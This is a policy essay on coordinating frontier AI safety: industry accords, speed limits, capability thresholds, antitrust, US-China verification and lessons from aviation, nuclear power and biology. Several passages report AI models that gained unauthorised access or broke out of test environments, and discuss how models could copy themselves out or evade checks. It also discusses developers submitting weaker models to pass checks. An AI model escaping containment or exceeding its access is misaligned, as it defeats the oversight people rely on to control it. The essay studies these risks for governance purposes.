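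Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would operate without government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body could supply the common minimum that the accord lacks, or its standards could settle at a level that almost any developer can reach, as the American Petroleum Institute's did for operators. The outcome will depend largely on whether the three companies can be outvoted and whether a developer that fails the standard loses anything.

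### Amodei's speed limit

None of these arrangements limits how fast a company may develop AI. In November Amodei outlined five principles for a law that would. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

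The first three principles would require developers to do several things they already do to some extent. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The last two principles are new and much harder to specify. In September Amodei described the aim as slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", which an inspector could not check. He presents the November version as an early outline.

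Any speed limit needs a measure of speed. One obvious measure is the share of computing power that a developer spends on research. Inspectors could in principle verify this share from records of chip use, but limiting it controls speed only loosely, because the total amount of computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. The same share would also produce more progress as AI gets better at research.

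The other candidate is capability, and Gan's formulas show why someone might want to limit how quickly it rises. If regulators divided the rise in capability over the takeoff period into four equal steps, racing developers in Gan's scenario would take about 11 months over the first, four over the second, two over the third and one over the last. A speed limit requiring at least six months for every step would not affect the first step, but it would stretch the whole period from 18 months to about 29. Most of the extra time would fall near the end, when most of the danger also occurs in Gan's scenario.

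A regulator would have to build the capability scale that Gan can assume. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed applied only to well-specified tasks, and Google DeepMind relies on its own internal index. Two companies using different scales could obey the same limit and still progress at very different speeds.

### OpenAI's thresholds

Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI itself published the company's proposal, "People must remain in control of the future", on 30 November. It would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and people's capabilities grew. Whenever developers reached a threshold, they would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks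 before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis of the proposal, finds that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring check.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity takes few resources to calculate and is a single number that falls steadily as models improve. OpenAI has published how its own scores have changed.

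Perplexity has drawbacks as a tripwire, though. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way. Later stages of training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also submit a weaker version of its model to avoid a check. Other tests could catch some of this, but the outcome would then depend on how the reviewers weigh them. OpenAI has not settled who the reviewers would be or whether they could order a pause.

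Amodei's speed limit would slow everyone down even if nobody could prove that a model was safe. OpenAI's thresholds would allow any speed between checks. In Gan's scenario, the first step takes 11 months and the final step takes one, so a two-month check would be a short interruption at first but would end up twice as long as the step before it. The pressure to rush the check would therefore grow as the models became more dangerous. The first company to pass a check would also gain a lead over those still waiting. This would reward safety research, which is an advantage over a speed limit, but it would also give each company a reason to press for an early pass, as Boeing did with the FAA.

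OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models hurt its competitive position. Shared thresholds would be a way to spread the burden of pausing among developers.

### Whether competition law stands in the way

An agreement among rivals to release better products more slowly resembles the collusion that competition law exists to prevent. The German carmakers who met to discuss technical standards also agreed not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies would be limiting progress for safety, a much better reason, but a court would still ask what customers had lost.

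Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address AI safety. Lehane agreed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, and cited the airlines as a precedent. The law partly supports them. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards work under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against any harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. But Gan also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

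Altman is probably right about the steps companies have taken so far, because sharing test methods and giving evaluators access do not restrict what anyone sells. A joint limit on speed is a harder case, and Amodei has said some forms would need the government's support. If a law set the limit, the companies would be obeying a regulator instead of making a deal with one another.

Congress has considered a narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but that no AI measure was likely to pass before the end of the year. The proposal would protect the exchange of warnings but would not make agreements on speed any less uncertain.

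### Everyone who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. Their absence matters more for a limit on speed than for the audits. An audit at Google is useful even if nobody audits Alibaba, but a company that slows down while a competitor keeps going may lose its customers and do little to reduce the danger.

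Models with freely downloadable weights are a separate difficulty. In early December, Alibaba released one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, that people can run at home. The accord's first layer calls for monitoring during deployment, but a developer cannot monitor copies on other people's computers or withdraw them when a fault appears. Outsiders can at least test such a model without asking permission, as they can with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If the best open models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, a year-long pause at the frontier would let the open models catch up unless their developers also slowed down. Those developers might slow down if they depend on copying the leaders.

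Investors haven't signed any agreements either, and many of them have put in money expecting rapid progress. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that money is due over many years, and the company will find it easier to pay if its models keep improving quickly. A developer in this position would find a long pause very hard to afford, even if its promises to accept audits were sincere.

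### The United States and China

During a state visit by Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It would be used only after something had gone wrong, and it would not require either country to test a model or slow down.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal on 2 October, three days after he signed the accord. He had already called fears about AI's threat to humanity "a hoax". Amodei wants cooperation with China but does not expect much of it soon. His September essay ranked possible agreements by difficulty, starting with the easiest, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models before release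 would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

Those treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles. *Who Can Say No?* notes that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open missile sites to each other's inspectors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed something similar for AI. Under its Plan A, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in data centres the inspectors had audited.

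*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines when a pause like this would hold. Both countries gain if both show restraint, but each must have enough time to respond if the other cheats. That time shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In a hypothetical example, a secret project launched at the start would need a year to pull ahead. If it starts later with four times the computing power, and its work speeds up in proportion, it needs only three months. Inspections that would have caught it with time to spare in the first year might then come too late.

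The same paper gives a reason for caution about starting with American rules alone. In a version of its model where the trailing country keeps racing, two restrictions on the leader lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. This result applies to rules that restrain the leading country while the other races, so it is not an argument against audits that don't affect the speed of development.

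### How the arrangements score

Two of the five conditions for successful coordination depend mainly on the industry itself. AI developers partly share a fate. After the incident with Anthropic's test model, the task force sent its warning to every company, but a developer can also win customers when a rival has problems. Few firms are at the frontier and many are behind it, so the six signatories can easily watch one another but do not include every firm that matters. The arrangements differ on the other three conditions.

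| Arrangement | Visible conduct | Real sanctions | State ready to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Low: members choose what to report | None | Only as a channel between companies and the task force |
| Cross-testing in 2025 | Fairly high, but for a single round | Bad publicity | No |
| Embedded evaluators | High inside the company, uncertain outside | Bad publicity | No |
| White House Accord | Moderate: auditors and directors see the results | No stated penalty | Partly: a task force, but no new powers |
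| Planned standards body | Not yet known | Not yet known | No government oversight planned |

The embedded evaluators do best on visibility, and may eventually see more of a developer than INPO sees of a reactor operator. Sanctions are by far the weakest column. In the older industries, better information achieved little when no consequences followed, as both Peach Bottom and the certification of chemical companies showed.

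The last column is harder to judge than it looks, because the US government has no general power to stop a dangerous model but still held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer. Developers therefore have some reason to fear the government, but they cannot predict what would lead it to intervene, so the threat does less to encourage any particular precaution than a published rule would.

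### A start, or a substitute

Gan finds that the accord does not change the speed of the race, because each developer still gains as much as before by arriving early. Turning the four layers into law would not change this, because the law would require the audits but still let each company choose its own speed.

People who prefer the accord to waiting for something better can reasonably reply that no treaty with China is on offer and that Congress is unlikely to limit the speed of AI development soon. Altman's argument against waiting for legislation applies even more strongly to a treaty. The accord's signatories commit to the controls whether or not a law ever requires them, and a company can hire an auditor this month.

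Gan's own figures partly support this reply. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent as long as developers kept to the same speed. Developers would respond by racing faster, which would raise the risk to 66 percent and cancel about a quarter of the improvement. A 66 percent risk is still terrible, and Gan does not estimate whether real audits would have anything like this effect, but the example shows that a policy can be worth having even if it does nothing to slow developers down.

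The audits could also help prepare for a limit on research or capability. Enforcing one would require inspectors who know what is happening inside the companies, and such inspectors would begin to get their training through the accord and the embedded evaluators.

The danger is that politicians will treat the accord as sufficient. Amodei told reporters at the signing that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Responsible Care improved the chemical industry's reputation without making its members cleaner, and the accord could reduce pressure for stronger rules in the same way. The accord would deserve more confidence if an auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a valuable model until the fault was fixed.

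## How far the comparison with older industries carries over to AI

Judging the White House accord by what happened under Responsible Care assumes that AI developers will respond to audits much as chemical companies did. The broader case for coordination makes a similar assumption. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Coordination made some hazardous industries safer.
2. It did so through mechanisms that people can identify, such as pooled incident reports, peer inspection, common rules and the power to halt operations.
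3. Those mechanisms could also work in AI.
4. Therefore AI safety depends more on coordination than on how the leading developer behaves.

The evidence that coordination helped is fairly good for aviation and weaker for nuclear power, where nobody has isolated INPO's contribution. The mechanisms are easiest to see in particular episodes, such as when pilots' pooled reports exposed the false terrain warnings. The claim about AI is more doubtful, because it holds only if AI resembles reactors and airliners in the ways that let those mechanisms work.

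### Six features compared

| | Reactors and airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures that give warning | Many, in agreed categories | Many, but without agreed definitions |
| How long designs last | Decades | Months |
| Knowledge of safe operation | Largely settled | Partial for today's models, missing for far more capable ones |
| Copying the product | Takes a factory or a building site | Takes a download, once the model is out |
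| First disaster | Industry and public survived it | Disputed |
| Power to order a halt | A regulator with clear legal authority | Improvised |

AI developers have many small failures to learn from. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time before July. Anthropic learned from an email its Mythos model sent to a researcher that the model had gained unauthorised access.

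But the industry is poorly organised to learn from these failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what happened in July. Booth reports that the relevant laws in California and New York apply only when an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The New York law's sponsor, Alex Bores, says the legislature's version would have required disclosure, and that the final version dropped that requirement after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

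Better laws could fix much of this. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a scheme borrowed from other security-critical industries. Developers would decide beforehand what counts as an incident and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would then contain the problem and use it to strengthen defences. A harder problem is that small AI failures may not resemble large ones, whereas near misses in aviation often resemble crashes. A model that emails a researcher reveals its own failure, but a more capable model might not, so developers could learn from pooled reports mostly about the failures that are easiest to notice.

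Lessons also become outdated faster in AI. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team could still learn from accidents a decade old, but a developer who studied the AI systems of 2016 would learn little about those of 2026. Fixes can also be much faster. US airlines took years to fit new terrain warning systems, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once.

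INPO's evaluators could recognise a badly run control room because they knew what a good one looked like. Outsiders have similar knowledge about some AI precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect systems from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be isolated but could still reach a service for downloading software, and the OpenAI employee said that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. A common rule could require isolation and monitoring without any new research.

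The same employee said that developers could never block every escape route a creative AI might find. Nobody yet knows what a common rule should require for models far more capable than people. De Havilland and its regulator once had a similar gap in their knowledge of metal fatigue, but aviation closed such gaps by studying aircraft that had crashed.

A halt is harder to enforce on AI models than on aircraft because models can be copied. The FAA could ground every American MD-11 because it knew who owned them, but nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Some researchers therefore propose regulating the chips that train and run models, which are physical objects from a small number of suppliers.

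The authority to order a halt is also unsettled. Over the summer, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 to comply with export controls. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers can lose a flagship product with little warning. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the administration's current arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the framework behind it was still unpublished in October.

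In July, members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still unclear who would give such an order, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* examined three proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law.

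Given these differences, the claim about AI holds only in part. Pooled reports, inspections and rules about known precautions could work with ordinary legislation. A halt would work on models that developers still control. Aviation became much safer by learning slowly from repeated accidents, and this is the part least likely to carry over to AI.

### What researchers take from the comparison

Simpson and colleagues are among the more hopeful, arguing that voluntary initiatives can reduce AI risks without burdening companies excessively. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. But by their own account, such groups had been key to safety in both of the industries they studied. Their cases can therefore show how a voluntary group succeeds, but not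 how often. Including the chemical and offshore oil industries would have lowered the success rate.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Those on domestic safety regulation are quite optimistic. Several propose a single oversight body with a clear mandate, and one proposes requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset limit, as nuclear operators must. Works on international institutions are more cautious. They note that inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, that private companies dominate AI, and that governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

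The review covers only works that make recommendations for AI. It would leave out a historian who studied nuclear regulation and found nothing to recommend, so the optimism is weaker evidence than it looks. Hatz also reports that several of these researchers acknowledge a basic limit, that nuclear history happened once and nobody can rerun it with different institutions.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because it can reveal what is likely to fail. Two failures in the review are relevant to plans for a careful leader. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will not accept AI agreements that lock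 in one country's advantage. Ord looked at the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extreme secrecy. He concludes that a leading AI project should not postpone its safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and it would have little time.

### When prevention fails

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks developers have neglected a different kind of coordination, which is planning who should do what after an accident. Their policies mostly cover prevention. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The developer, cloud companies and several governments would need to agree on a response, and some of them might be discussing such a situation for the first time.

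Other fields have systems for handling emergencies. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents. Mengesha gives three reasons why building similar systems for AI is harder. AI harms cross the boundaries between fields, which makes them difficult to classify. They may also be more severe and leave less time to respond, so institutions cannot safely learn by trial and error. Finally, the older systems built trust over decades, whereas systems for AI need to work before the first AI disaster.

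The proposed remedy is a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans to look for gaps that are hard to see in any single plan. For example, a developer's plan might rely on a cloud company to switch off certain servers within an hour, while the cloud company's plan requires a court order first.

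Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. Certification of chemical companies is a reason to doubt this where a precaution is expensive. Emergency response is more promising, because once a model has escaped, most parties want to contain it and mainly need to know what the others will do. But preparation costs money and mostly benefits other people. Mengesha therefore proposes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. He admits that some companies might file plans they had no ability or intention to carry out.

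### The industries people cite

Most of the older institutions followed a disaster. Utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal, and the FAA began its confidential reporting programme after the TWA crash. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, finds the same pattern in finance and cybersecurity.

Success stories from older industries are hard to interpret. If industries set up safety institutions only after living through a disaster, every industry with such an institution will be a survivor, whether or not the institution helped. Passenger airships largely disappeared after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, and few people now study their safety institutions for guidance. Stories about careful leaders have the same flaw, since a careful company that went bankrupt early is easy to forget. Including failures such as offshore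 oil reduces the bias, but nobody can consult the history of an industry whose first accident was too large to recover from, which is the outcome that worries many people about AI.

AI would avoid this pattern if a serious warning came without a disaster. Older industries often failed to act on such warnings. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 and United's near miss in 1974 changed little outside the companies involved until another crew made the same mistake.

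*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) recalls a saying in the nuclear industry that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". Something similar may have happened in AI after the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Lawmakers cited the incident in the shutdown bill, and the White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord's text says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. In a September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults said that AI development should pause.

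It is uncertain how much of this the July incident caused, since other incidents followed it and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned just before the September calls for restraint. People also disagreed about what the incident meant. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the writer Nate Soares called it a warning not to make models any smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replied that the same abilities help defenders, and that investors take OpenAI's stories of dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had already listed, as an unsolved research question, how a warning leads to useful change.

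The incident has served as a warning, but so far a weak one. It helped to produce promises and bills, while Three Mile Island produced a working inspectorate. Even a real disaster might not lead to more, because crises "have not reliably produced good governance", as Chatham House puts it. The institute thinks the result depends heavily on the institutions and technical skills in place before a crisis, which is a reason to build even modest ones now.

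### Asilomar

Biologists have shown that coordination can come before a disaster. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

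The biologists had some advantages that AI developers lack. Most were academics, and the biotechnology industry barely existed, so a delay of several months threatened careers and prizes but not huge investments. The National Institutes of Health also paid for much of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the guidelines. Because the danger was smaller than many feared, nobody can say whether the precautions prevented anything.

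The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds few attempts at self-governance, mainly because powerful technologies with both good and harmful uses are rare and governments developed many of them. The small number of attempts is therefore not strong evidence that self-governance usually fails. Asilomar shows that people can coordinate before anybody dies, but it is a poor guide to what companies will do with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

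### From "could work" to "matters more"

Even if every mechanism could work in AI, that would not show that coordination matters more than how careful the leader is. Developers might never adopt the mechanisms, or might adopt them without penalties. Most of the historical evidence also covers only the effects of coordination. Researchers have measured what happened when companies joined an association or came under a new rule, but they have rarely been able to compare an industry that has a careful leader and no institutions with one that has institutions and a careless leader.

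Offshore oil is the closest comparison to AI. The example set by Exxon and Shell did not raise American standards, while the death rate was much lower in European waters, where the rules were stricter. This evidence favours coordination but is not conclusive.

The leading AI developer may have more influence than Shell had. Its model could be far more dangerous than its rivals' models, whereas oil companies' wells are much alike. The AI industry also still lacks methods for controlling the most capable systems, so institutions have no such methods to spread yet. A developer with the strongest models may be in the best position to find them, because some problems might appear only in those models.

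Both advantages shrink as rivals catch up, since any of them could then cause the accident or ignore a safety method the leader published. Open models are only months behind, so a leader may have little time in which its own care is enough to prevent an accident.
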